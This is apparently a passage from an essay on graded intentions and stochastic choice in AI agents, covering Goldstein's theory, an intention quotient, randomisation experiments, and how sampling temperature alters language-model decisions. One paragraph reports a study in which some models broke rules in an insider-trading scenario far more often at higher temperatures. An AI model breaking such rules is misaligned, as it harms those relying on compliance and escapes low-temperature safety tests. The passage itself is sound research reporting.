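Goldstein defines degrees of intention in terms of dispositions, which also come in degrees. On a theory he takes from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the relevant cases. He picks out three dispositions from Bratman's account: to do the act, not to reconsider it, and to look for means to it. An agent's degree of intention is a weighted average of the proportions of cases in which it manifests each disposition. He leaves the weights open and says they are probably vague and depend on context. An agent has an all-out intention when the degree is high enough.

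He then argues that a rational agent's degrees obey the probability calculus. They can't be negative, since no proportion is. An act that happens whatever the agent does, such as either sending or not sending, has degree 1. If two acts exclude each other, the degree for doing one or the other is the sum of their degrees. He argues that each of the three dispositions satisfies these rules, and an average of probability functions is also a probability function.

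The sum rule clearly holds for acting. An agent that sends in 70 percent of cases and waits in 30 percent does one or the other in all of them. For looking for means, Goldstein relies on the doubtful assumption that any means sufficient for achieving one of two ends is sufficient for achieving a particular one of them. Suppose a traveller pays an agency to book whichever of Italy and Austria turns out cheaper. The payment is enough to get him to one of the two countries, but not to Italy in particular or to Austria in particular. His disposition to look for means is then 1 for going to Italy or Austria and 0 for going to each one, yet he isn't irrational. The same problem affects reconsideration, because he may be firmly settled on going to one of the two while the choice between them remains open.

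Goldstein's second argument does not depend on these three dispositions. He adapts it from James Joyce's defence of probabilistic credences. He proposes that intentions are better the closer they are to the best outcome, just as credences are better the closer they are to the truth. The ideal degree of intention would be 1 for every act that belongs to the best outcome and 0 for every other act. One can score an agent's degrees of intention by summing their squared distances from this ideal, so a lower score is better.

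Suppose an agent intends to send to degree 0.7 and to wait to degree 0.5. These add up to 1.2, which breaks the sum rule. If sending is best, these degrees score 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, while degrees of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If waiting is best, the scores are 0.74 and 0.72. The second pair comes closer whichever act is best, so the agent has no reason to keep the first. Bruno de Finetti proved that degrees have a better alternative of this kind exactly when they break the probability rules.

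The weak point of the argument is the assumption that intentions should match the best outcome rather than help to bring it about. Goldstein defends it with a puzzle from Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you need not drink it to get the money. If intentions were good because of what they cause, you ought to intend to drink the toxin, but this intention seems irrational. The matching view explains why, since the best outcome does not include drinking it.

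The two arguments lead to different conclusions about the traveller who pays the agency. If staying at home is ruled out, a degree of 0.5 for each country always comes closer to the best outcome than a degree of 0 for each. The matching argument therefore implies that he should half intend to go to Italy, while the argument from the disposition to look for means implies that he does not intend to go there at all.

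A similar calculation gives the threshold for an all-out intention. If an intention gains R when it fits the best outcome and loses W when it conflicts with it, the agent should have an all-out intention whenever its degree of intention is above W/(W + R). An agent that intends to degree 0.7 to send should therefore all-out intend to send if W is twice R, which puts the threshold at about 0.67, but not if W is three times R, which puts it at 0.75.

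### From a 0.7 probability to a 0.7 intention

If Goldstein is right, degrees of intention have the same mathematical form as action probabilities. Both lie between 0 and 1, and when two acts exclude each other, the value for doing one or the other is the sum of their separate values. If the relevant cases are restarts of the office agent from the same state, the strength of its disposition to send equals its probability of sending, 0.7.

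That is only one of the three dispositions, however. The table compares two agents that send equally often and gives the dispositions equal weight.

| Proportion of cases in which the agent | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| sends the email | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| takes steps towards sending | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| settles on sending and does not reconsider | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| **Degree of intention to send** | **0.85** | **0.35** |

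The first agent nearly always prepares to send and keeps to the plan, but something often stops it at the end. The second seldom plans to send but often sends on impulse. Their intentions would both have degree 0.7 only if the degree depended on action alone, which would discard most of Bratman's account.

The disposition to act can also be a poor guide to intention by itself. Suppose the client's phone buzzes whenever the email arrives. The office agent then makes the phone buzz in 70 percent of runs, although it has no plan to do so. With equal weights and scores of zero on the other two dispositions, its degree of intention to make the phone buzz would be 0.23, which already seems too high. The disposition to act can also understate intention. Goldstein admits that an agent may strongly intend something so difficult that it rarely succeeds. He suggests replacing the disposition to act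 with a disposition to try, but notes that this would complicate his proof of the sum rule.

The strength of a disposition also depends on which cases count as relevant. A glass is fragile because of what would happen across many different knocks, whereas the hundred restarts repeat a single situation and change only the random numbers. An agent that sends in 70 percent of the restarts might send in 99 percent if the user had phrased the instructions slightly differently. If those phrasings count as well, its disposition to send could be much stronger than 0.7.

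"The agent has a 0.7 intention to send" can describe either a partial intention or a mixed one. An agent that partly intends to send is not fully committed to sending. It sometimes attaches the file and carries on, and at other times reopens the question or makes no preparations. An agent with a mixed intention intends to send with probability 0.7. It may have no such doubts, and it can prepare for both outcomes in advance. In Goldstein's terms, its degree of intention could be close to 1 for holding a lottery with a 0.7 chance of sending, and much lower for sending itself.

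*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (Werner, 2025) defines a probabilistic intention that differs from both. An agent plans an outcome with probability p if, among the futures its strategy leaves open, those in which the outcome occurs have a total probability of p. For example, if an office agent always sends its message but the mail server loses three messages in ten, the agent plans delivery with probability 0.7, and all of the uncertainty comes from the server.

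Intentions can also vary in strength without being partial. Werner describes an agent that stays committed to an outcome only while its utility remains above some level. One office agent might abandon the plan to send as soon as the file proves hard to find, while another gives up only after an hour's search. Both have settled on sending, but the second has the firmer intention. To measure this strength, the engineer would have to make sending harder and harder until the agent gives up, rather than count how often it sends.

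### Measuring the evidence for an intention

Computer scientists also measure how strongly an agent's behaviour points to an intention. Cano Córdoba (2025) develops one such measure in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, for deciding who is accountable when an autonomous system causes harm. He models the world as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The agent is a deterministic policy with no memory of earlier states. A possible intention is a set of states the agent might be trying to reach.

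If the agent knew its environment perfectly and acted optimally, intending a goal would mean following a policy that makes reaching it as likely as possible. Real agents fall short of this because of incomplete training, competing goals or an inaccurate model of the world. Cano Córdoba therefore measures where the agent's policy lies between the worst and the best available policies for reaching the goal:

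intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the possible goal is that the client has an approved reply by five. The best policy achieves this with probability 0.9, since the user might be unreachable. The worst achieves it with probability 0.1, since the user might notice the draft and send it. If the office agent's policy achieves it with probability 0.66, the quotient is (0.66 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7. The agent in this model never randomises, so the 0.7 is not the probability of any action. All the chance comes from the user and the rest of the environment.

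The quotient also depends on which policies one includes in the comparison. If the best policy relied on phoning the user at home, and one excluded it as unreasonable, the best remaining policy might reach the goal with probability 0.7. The same behaviour would then have a quotient of 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8.

The denominator, which Cano Córdoba calls agency, measures how much difference the agent can make. When it is small, even a high quotient is weak evidence of intention. In his case study, a simulated car that he programmed to hit a pedestrian when it could does so on a wet road where a parked truck blocks the view. He counts a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence that the car intended the collision and one of at most 0.25 as evidence that it did not, provided that agency is at least 0.5. In the original sequence of events, the quotient was 0.73 but agency was only 0.18, because a car on that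 road could do little to cause or avoid a collision. He then varied the slipperiness of the road, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 versions of the scene, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and agency reached 0.50, enough to count as evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian.

A second car, which he had programmed to ignore the pedestrian, had a quotient of 0.53 after 100 versions, and the method was inconclusive. This car had no aim concerning the pedestrian, yet it would half intend the collision if the quotient were a degree of intention. A third, cautious car had a quotient of 0.14. The results match how he built the cars, but he did not compare them with people's judgements of intent.

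Cano Córdoba claims only to measure evidence of intentional behaviour, because the model leaves out what the agent believes. In his example, a car whose camera misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 would show strong evidence of intending to speed, though it was trying to obey the signs.

He notes that the definitions extend to policies that randomise. The simplest goal for the office agent is that the email goes out now. Always sending achieves this with probability 1 and always waiting with probability 0, so an agent that sends in 70 percent of runs has a quotient of 0.7 and an agency of 1. A program that decides whether to send by tossing a coin weighted 70:30 has the same scores. A quotient of 0.7 falls between the car study's two thresholds, so it doesn't count as evidence for or against an intention to send.

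## Which experiments separate deliberate randomising from graded preference?

People who give different answers to the same question may be comparing the options noisily, or they may want to spread their answers across the options. Economists have tried to tell these explanations apart by changing how they repeat the question and by offering people a coin to toss.

### The same question far apart and in a row

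Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose between lotteries. Each lottery paid tokens worth five cents each, and the number depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In three of the ten pairs, one lottery dominated the other, paying at least as much on every roll and more on some. In three easy pairs, one lottery was clearly better without dominating. One of these pairs offered a certain 85 tokens or an equal chance of 12, 14, 16 or 96. In the four hard pairs, neither lottery was obviously better. For example, students chose between a lottery that paid 10 or 90 with equal probability and one that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56.

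In the first part, each pair came up four times among other questions, and nobody told the students to expect repeats. On one of the four occasions they could also pay a token to have the computer toss a fair coin between the lotteries. In a later part, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance.

The experimenters picked one decision at random and paid only for that one. If it came from a question where a student had chosen lottery A twice and lottery B once, the student had a two-thirds chance of playing A. Students could therefore choose a mixture of the two lotteries by varying their answers.

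Ninety percent of the students varied their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 percent did so when the repetitions were in a row.

| Pattern of answers | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Varied both far apart and in a row, never on a dominated pair | 61% |
| Varied only when far apart | 23% |
| Never varied | 6% |
| Varied in both parts, including on a dominated pair | 6% |
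| Varied only in a row | 4% |

Almost all the variation was on hard pairs. On each of these, between 33 and 48 percent of students made different choices when the same pair was repeated in a row. Over the whole experiment, 29 percent paid to use the coin at least once, again mostly on hard pairs.

When people vary their answers to the same question repeated in a row, the variation is harder to attribute to noise. Random utility models usually explain varying choices by shifts in mood, information or circumstances, which should hardly change within a few seconds. In the drift-diffusion model, another account of noisy choice, a person accumulates unreliable evidence for each option until the total crosses a threshold. Someone who has just crossed it has no obvious reason to start again. On either account, answers should vary when the repetitions are far apart but not when they are in a row.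 Only 23 percent of the students fitted that pattern.

Agranov and Ortoleva admit that this argument needs utilities to stay fixed across consecutive repetitions. If each option's utility receives a new shock every time, even when the person knows the question is the same, a random utility model also predicts that their choices will vary across those repetitions.

Response times somewhat support their assumption. On hard pairs, the median student took 7 seconds over the first of three consecutive repetitions and 2 seconds over each of the others. Two seconds is about as long as it takes to move a mouse and click, so the students do not seem to have compared the lotteries afresh each time.

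Most students also said they had varied their answers on purpose. Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row. Of these students, 41 said they had done so deliberately, 6 said they had changed their minds and 1 was indifferent. Hedging and diversification were the most common reasons. One student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." But mixing two lotteries never gives a higher expected number of tokens than always choosing the one with the higher expected number. People can therefore vary their answers deliberately because they misunderstand diversification, rather than because they prefer what the mixture offers.

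A smaller experiment raised the stakes tenfold. It asked 26 students at another university about the pair described above three times in a row, and half of them varied their answers, compared with 45 percent in the main experiment. If p is the probability of choosing a given lottery, three independent answers are not all the same with probability 3p(1 − p), so if everyone were alike, 45 percent would imply a p of about 0.82. A simple softmax with the same noise and ten times the gap in value then predicts that fewer than one person in 100,000 would vary. Real people differ from one another, and their noise may grow with the sums involved, but the result still counts against a model with fixed noise.

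Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the main design while recording how people moved the mouse. When the repetitions were far apart, 84 percent of people varied their choices, compared with 65 percent when the repetitions were in a row. The mouse's path to the chosen lottery became straighter after the first of several consecutive repetitions, but not across distant ones. They take this as a sign that people plan their answers when they know a question will repeat. However, 24 percent varied their choices on dominated pairs in the distant repetitions, compared with 6 percent in the original, and a wish to hedge cannot explain that.

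### Does noise explain the same results?

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary inconsistency mostly reflects strength of preference. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in expected utility explained little once they controlled for whether a pair was hard. But the lotteries in hard pairs differed in expected value by at most 7.25 tokens, and those in easy pairs by at least 15, so the label "hard" already contained most of the information about how close the options were. Agranov and Ortoleva had also selected the hard pairs using a pilot in which people split evenly and answered slowly, both signs of near-indifference.

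To add pairs of intermediate difficulty, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs, 30 of them new. Each student saw every pair four times, never twice in a row. The researchers estimated each student's utilities from 20 other pairs. On the 37 pairs, students chose less consistently when the estimated utilities were closer.

The students then saw the 37 pairs again and could choose an urn for each. An urn held four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, so a student could choose either lottery for certain or a mixture of 25:75, 50:50 or 75:25. Four repeated choices can produce the same proportions. If a student's earlier choices had varied because the student wanted a mixture, the proportions in the urn should have matched those in the earlier choices.

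Students asked for a mixture in 945 cases, and their earlier choices matched it in only 15 percent of these. Independent draws from the mixtures they asked for would have matched about 41 percent of the time. That rate is below half because even random choices often miss an exact match. Someone who tosses a mental coin for each of four choices, for example, will choose each lottery exactly twice only 37.5 percent of the time. In 61 percent of the 945 cases, the student had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times, which independent draws would produce in only 25 percent.

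Students whose repeated choices varied more also asked for more mixing, and the pairs of options that produced the most variation also had the most mixing. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that closeness in value causes both the variation and the mixing, because a person choosing between nearly equal options may also be more willing to let an urn decide.

They tested this with 225 people online, who could choose either lottery or have a free coin toss decide between them. For half the decisions, a "tax" halved every possible payment, which brought the two lotteries closer in value. The share of decisions left to the coin rose from 4.66 to 5.48 percent. The effect is in the predicted direction but small, and people may just have taken less care with smaller sums.

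A third experiment, with 221 people, varied the price of the coin. Participants used it in 11.89 percent of decisions when it was free and 4.48 percent when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. But 56 people (25 percent) paid for it at least once, close to the 29 percent in the original experiment. How often people used the coin was almost unrelated to how inconsistent their choices were without it.

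Dominated pairs are a problem for the simplest account of strength of preference, in which each option's value fluctuates independently by the same amount. In the original experiment, nobody varied their choice between a sure 98 tokens and a sure 103, but 45 percent varied on a hard pair whose expected values differed by 5.5 tokens. On that account, the two rates should have been similar. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept this objection and point to models in which a person's taste for risk fluctuates instead. Someone whose caution varies may switch between a safe and a risky lottery, but will prefer 103 tokens to 98 at every level of caution.

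The two groups disagree less about announced repetitions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call them convincing evidence that some people like to randomise when the possibility is obvious, but add that the announcement may suggest to people that the experimenter wants varied answers. They mainly object to inferring a wish to randomise from repetitions that people did not know about. The office agent's hundred restarts are repetitions of that kind.

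### Offering people their own mixture

If someone randomises because they prefer the mixture to either option alone, they should keep it when they can. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) tested this with 900 people online. Each person first made a mixture of two lotteries, either by moving a slider or by answering the same question ten times. They then chose between that mixture and one of the lotteries in it, and could mix again.

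Suppose someone gave lottery A 70 percent of the weight and B 30 percent. If they strictly prefer this mixture to everything else on offer, they should put all the weight on the mixture in the second part. If the 70 percent came from a noisy comparison of A and B, A is probably the better lottery, and so also better than a mixture that contains some B. They should then put more than half the weight on A.

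In about half of the slider answers, people put all the weight on one lottery. In 15 percent of the remaining cases, they later put at least nine tenths of the weight on the mixture, compared with the 18 percent that random answers would produce. In about 76 percent, they leaned the way noisy choice predicts, but random answers would already lean that way in 60 percent of cases, or 69 percent given the mixtures people had actually made.

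Some people may not have recognised their own mixtures. When Adeney told another group that their mixtures would be offered back to them, the share who kept them rose to 24 percent. Some may also have rejected their mixture because it looked complicated, since people gave less weight to lotteries with more possible outcomes and a mixture usually has more outcomes than its parts. But answering ten times closely resembles an announced repetition, and only 11 percent of the people who did so kept the mixture. So most people did not want a lottery with the proportions they had produced.

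This test can also separate the two kinds of error-prone agent. Suppose the office agent can send the email outright or hand the decision to a device that sends with probability 0.7. An agent that wants the 70:30 mixture should always use the device. For a softmax agent, sending beats waiting by 0.85 units of noise, so sending outright beats using the device by 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25 units, and the agent sends outright in 56 percent of runs. An agent that always prefers sending but slips in 30 percent of runs sends outright in the other 70 percent.

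### Indifference and indecision

People's choices may also vary because they have no strict preference between the options. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) distinguishes indifferent agents, who regard the options as equally good, from indecisive agents, who cannot compare them.

One of their examples shows how choices can reveal the difference. In a version for the office agent, the agent has three options: wait, send a clean draft, or send the same draft with a misspelled name. Suppose it splits evenly between waiting and sending the clean draft, and between waiting and sending the misspelled one, but always chooses the clean draft over the misspelled one. It can't be indifferent in both of the first two choices, because then it would also be indifferent between the drafts. A more natural interpretation is that it can't compare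 waiting with sending, although it knows which draft is better.

A single softmax scale cannot produce this pattern either, since two options that each tie with waiting must tie with each other. But a mixture of orderings can, if half the runs rank waiting above both drafts and half rank it below both. Every run would then have a definite ranking, so although the pattern rules out indifference, it does not prove indecision.

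Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that their test for indifference is crude because it considers whether an agent ever chooses an option, but not how often. An agent that chooses x over y 99 percent of the time can count as indifferent, though it more plausibly prefers x and occasionally chooses y by mistake. The problem is worse for language models. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a model would count as indifferent between all its options if its probabilities were read exactly. An engineer would have to ignore options below some small probability, and the result could depend on the threshold chosen.

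They also describe experimentation, in which an agent prefers one option but occasionally tries the others, choosing lower-ranked ones less often. Luce's model meets their conditions for both indifference and experimentation, so we cannot tell the two apart from choice frequencies that fit a softmax.

Asking people directly may help. Gerasimou (2021) separately elicited indifference and inability to compare options in an experiment, and found that allowing for them can make models of choice more accurate. A language model can answer such questions too, but its answers are further outputs of the same policy, so the engineer would still have to check them against its choices.

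### Running the tests on a language model

None of these experiments involved a language model, but each part of their design has a counterpart for the office agent. Running the agent several times independently corresponds to repeating a question far apart. Mazeika and colleagues did this when they drew ten separate answers to the same question. Unlike a person, who may remember an earlier question, the agent starts each run with nothing from previous runs, so it cannot balance its choice against earlier ones. It could carry out a mixture only by drawing at random afresh in each run, as the forgetful driver does.

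To run the repetitions in a row, the engineer would tell the agent that it will face the same choice ten times in one conversation, and that the software will carry out only one of its answers, picked at random. Otherwise, the client might receive several copies of the email, and the agent would no longer face the same choice the tenth time as it did the first.

The number of sends in each conversation would then help distinguish three kinds of agent. An agent that draws independently with probability 0.7 sends exactly seven times in 27 percent of conversations, while one that plans to send seven times in ten does so in every conversation. An agent that settles on a preference at the start of each conversation and keeps to it sends ten times in 70 percent of conversations and never in the rest.

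Adamo and Coricelli similarly distinguish noise, which earlier choices don't affect, from deliberate randomising that corrects for them. The engineer can test a language model for this difference by editing the conversation to show, for example, seven sends and two waits. An agent that plans to send seven times in ten should then wait, while one whose choices are independent noise would still send with probability 0.7.

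Announcing that a choice will be repeated can make the agent's answers harder to interpret. The agent may copy its last answer, or it may vary its answers because the announcement sounds like a request for variety. To check for copying, the engineer can remove the earlier answers, keep the announcement, and see whether the odds of the next choice change. To check whether the announcement prompts variety, the engineer can announce ten repetitions of a choice between the clean draft and the misspelled one. If the agent varies its answers even here, it is not doing so to find a better mixture.

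A random-number tool would replace the coin, and each use would deduct a small amount from the agent's score. A single use would prove little. If a softmax agent sends rather than waits 70 percent of the time, and a free fair coin is worth exactly halfway between the two, it will choose the coin in 31 percent of runs when all three options are available. A deduction worth half a unit of noise lowers this only to 22 percent. Avoiding the tool would not show that the agent dislikes randomising, since it may be able to randomise through its own sampled output.

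The engineer could separately test whether the agent can do this reliably by asking it to send with probability 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and counting the sends in a hundred fresh runs at each level. A list of ten answers with seven sends would not demonstrate the same ability, because the agent can see its earlier answers as it writes the list. In a fresh run, it has to give the right probability to a single decision.

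The guard-and-thief game is a harder test because the model has to work out the probabilities itself. The engineer can ask the model to state the guard's probabilities, which are 0.7 for the left door in the original game, and to play the guard in many separate runs.

If the model states a probability of 0.7 for the left door but watches it in 95 runs of 100, it can describe the mixture without producing it. The engineer could then give it a random-number tool that it can use without penalty. If it uses the tool and then watches the left door in about 70 runs of 100, it probably lacked a way to randomise. If it ignores the tool and watches the left door as often as before, its correct description of the odds is not evidence that it intends to follow them.

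The models in Buchanan and Foster's experiments nearly always avoided dominated portfolios, as a deliberate randomiser should, but deterministic agents and agents with strong preferences do the same.

The table gives predictions for an agent that sends rather than waits in 70 percent of runs. Graded preference means a softmax with fixed, independent noise on each option, and error means a slip that is equally likely at any stakes. The deliberate randomiser is the earlier agent that multiplies its expected score for promptness by its expected score for caution. Other versions of each account can make different predictions. For example, noise in an agent's taste for risk never leads it to choose a dominated lottery, and an agent penalised for concentrated choices responds to higher stakes just as a softmax does.

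| Test | Graded preference | Error | Deliberate randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an option | Never sends more often | Never sends more often | Sends more often in some menus |
| Double all the payoffs | Sends in 84% of runs | Sends in 70% | Sends in 70% |
| Offer a slightly worse copy of an option | Chooses the copy nearly half the time | Chooses the copy 30% of the time | Never chooses the copy |
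| Announce ten repetitions, one of which counts | Seven sends on average | Seven sends on average | Seven sends on average, or exactly seven if it plans a quota |
| Offer a device that sends with probability 0.7, or sending outright | Sends outright in 56% of runs | Sends outright in 70% | Always uses the device |

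## What does temperature change, and does the setting belong to the agent?

The predictions for the office agent assume that its sampling temperature stays the same across tests. An operator can change how often the agent sends by changing the temperature, without changing the network. Anyone who treats the agent's 0.7 probability of sending as the strength of a preference or an intention therefore needs a reason to measure it at one temperature rather than another.

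### One choice at different temperatures

Dividing every score by the temperature T before the softmax has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

P_T(i) = P(i)^(1/T) / Σ P(j)^(1/T)

Here P(i) is the probability of option i at T = 1, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose the office agent decides by writing a single token, with probability 0.7 for "send" and 0.3 for "wait". A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, giving 0.49 and 0.09, so the agent sends with probability 0.49/0.58, or about 84 percent. It sends in 97 percent of runs at T = 0.25 and in 60 percent at T = 2. At very high temperatures the probabilities become nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster note that this happens across the whole vocabulary, so the agent would write gibberish.

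Sending stays more probable than waiting at all these temperatures, but how much more depends on the setting. The log odds of sending are 0.85/T, so halving the temperature doubles them. If the log odds measured the strength of the agent's preference, the operator would have doubled that strength by halving a number that the network never receives.

Ratios between log odds stay the same when the temperature changes. If the log odds of sending over waiting are twice those of waiting over deleting the draft, they are twice as large at every temperature. The prices a model would pay should therefore vary less with temperature than the frequencies of its choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated such prices and found that the values at temperature 0 were broadly representative of those at 0.7, though the spread between runs depended heavily on the model.

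### Actions with several wordings

When an action has more than one wording, temperature can change which action is more likely. Suppose the office agent can begin a send command with only one token, which has a probability of 0.40, but can begin to wait with either "Wait" (0.35) or "Hold" (0.25). At T = 1, it waits in 60 percent of runs. As T approaches 0, it almost always sends, because the send token is the most likely single token.

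At T = 0.5, the squared probabilities are 0.16 for sending and 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.185 for waiting, so waiting is still more likely, at 54 percent. At T = 0.25, the fourth powers are 0.0256 for sending and 0.0150 + 0.0039 = 0.0189 for waiting, so sending is more likely, at about 58 percent. The two are equally likely at a temperature of about 0.38. Under greedy decoding the agent always sends, because "send" is the most probable single token. Waiting becomes less likely than sending only because its probability is split between two tokens.

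Now suppose that both ways of waiting begin with the same token, "I", and differ only at the second. The two complete outputs still have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, so "I" has a probability of 0.60. Lowering the temperature now makes waiting more likely, because the first draw is between two tokens with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40.

| Temperature | Agent waits, if the two wordings differ at the first token | Agent waits, if they differ at the second token |
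|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 84% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

The two agents have the same probability distribution over complete outputs at T = 1, but under greedy decoding one always sends and the other always waits. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable output. The second agent produces a waiting output whose probability is 0.35 at T = 1, although the send command has a probability of 0.40.

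### Tokens and whole runs

The two agents would behave alike if temperature applied to whole runs, raising the probability of each complete output to the power 1/T and rescaling once at the end. Both would then send in 58 percent of runs at T = 0.25. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the rescaled distribution the power distribution and prove that ordinary low-temperature sampling does not produce it. They describe the belief that it does as a common misconception.

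Their proof compares the weight each rule gives to a token. The ordinary rule adds up the probabilities of the token's possible continuations, then raises the total to the power 1/T. The whole-run rule raises each continuation's probability to the same power, then adds up the results. For the second agent at T = 0.5, waiting has a weight of (0.35 + 0.25)² = 0.36 under the ordinary rule and 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.185 under the whole-run rule. Sending has a weight of 0.16 under both.

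Applying temperature to each token and applying it to whole runs can give almost completely different results. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, construct a case with only two tokens. In a version of that case, the office agent sends with one fixed command in 1 run out of 11. In the other 10, it waits, opening with the same token each time and then choosing among 1,000 equally likely continuations. Ordinary token-by-token sampling at T = 0.5 reduces the probability of sending from 9 percent to 1 percent. Applying the same temperature to the probabilities of whole runs raises it to 91 percent.

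The two rules agree when the possible continuations of each candidate next token are equally concentrated. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) measures this concentration by raising the probability of each of a token's possible continuations to the power 1/T and adding the results. At T = 0.5, a token with one certain continuation scores 1, while a token with two equally likely continuations scores 0.5. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the rules are identical for the last token of an output, since nothing follows it. Experiments that ask a model for a one-token answer therefore avoid the problem, but it remains for an agent that writes out its reasoning and commands.

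Applying temperature to whole runs could still change the order of the actions, because it penalises any action with many wordings. To keep the more probable action ahead at every setting, one would have to add up the probabilities of each action's wordings, then raise the totals to the power 1/T. Ordinary temperature settings do not do this.

Temperature also affects what the agent concludes before it acts. The agent described earlier concludes in 70 runs of 100 that the user has approved the draft. If that conclusion depends on one token, the agent will reach it in 84 percent of runs at T = 0.5. An operator who lowers the temperature so that the agent carries out its decisions more reliably therefore also makes it conclude more often that the user has approved. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) makes the general point that early tokens shape later ones, so a temperature other than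 1 can bias a model's average response as well as change its spread.

### Measured effects on preferences

In forced choices, rankings hardly change with temperature. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures and found correlations above 0.99. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B's preferences among 15 countries at T = 1 with those at five lower temperatures. A country's rank moved by about half a place on average at T = 0 and by less at the others. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found no significant difference between T = 0 and the vendors' recommended settings for any of eleven models.

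However, correlations and rankings cannot detect a change of scale. If every fitted utility doubled, the correlation with the original values would still be 1. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured consistency instead, and reports that five OpenAI models' moral answers rapidly became less consistent as temperature rose, while the order of the models stayed the same.

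Some results do not fit a simple softmax. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how much more likely a model was to adopt an opinion as more of the agents around it held that opinion. If each answer depended on one token with fixed scores, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should have made the response to the majority one-fifth as strong. For both models tested, the curves at the two temperatures nearly coincided. Perhaps the models were already close to certain on each prompt, and the intermediate rates came from differences between prompts. If the office agent's 70 percent came from similar differences between prompts, temperature might barely affect it.

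*PriceBench* (2026), which has models choose between offers as booking agents, found another exception. Gemma3 4B gave more weight to price at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, although one would expect added randomness to reduce that weight. The direction of the preference did not change. The study also retested five models that had chosen by list position regardless of the offers, and four still did so at the higher temperature.

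Actions in longer tasks can be much more sensitive to temperature. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested several models on a published insider-trading scenario. Violations by DeepSeek and Qwen models rose roughly tenfold as temperature increased, while a Mistral model broke the rules consistently. Changing the temperature shifted one model's violation rate by up to 48 percentage points. A developer who tested such a model only at a low temperature could easily conclude that it almost never breaks the rules.

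Temperature can also affect how well a model chooses. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), GPT-4o chose the gamble with the highest expected utility less often as the temperature rose. The study found no clear effect for Claude, but its test of Claude could not have detected even an effect as large as GPT-4o's. According to the paper, "temperature" also does not mean the same thing across providers.

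### Different outputs at temperature zero

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software uses greedy decoding instead. The same input should then always produce the same output, but on most commercial services it does not.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why a language model's output can vary even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order of the additions, so a user's output depends on how busy the server is. The paper found that the calculations behind a model's scores normally come out the same every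 time if the server handles exactly the same set of requests. Many engineers had instead attributed the variation to parallel processors finishing their work at unpredictable times. The differences in scores are tiny, but they can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, their improved version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

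An office agent with nearly equal scores for "send" and "wait" could thus send the email on a busy morning and wait on a quiet evening, with the same mailbox and settings. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, suggest that such unrepeatable behaviour might be a basis for agency in artificial systems. But the engineers removed it by fixing the order of some additions, without retraining the network, and it would be strange if that had taken away any agency the model had.

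Getting the same output every time would not show that the agent has settled on anything either. Under greedy decoding, an agent sends every time whether it gives "send" a probability of 0.501 or 0.999. The engineer could also get identical outputs at T = 1 by reusing the same random numbers in all hundred restarts, but that would repeat a single draw. To find out whether the agent has settled on sending, the engineer has to change something that might give it a reason to reconsider, or at least reword the instructions.

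### Is T = 1 special?

There is a good argument for treating the probabilities at T = 1 as the model's own. Pretraining applies the log loss to the softmax of the unscaled scores, so the model learns to match the text at T = 1. At T = 0.5, an act that 70 percent of writers chose would come up in 84 percent of runs. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes T = 1 as the model's unmodified distribution, and *From Model Choice to Model Belief* uses it for unbiased sampling.

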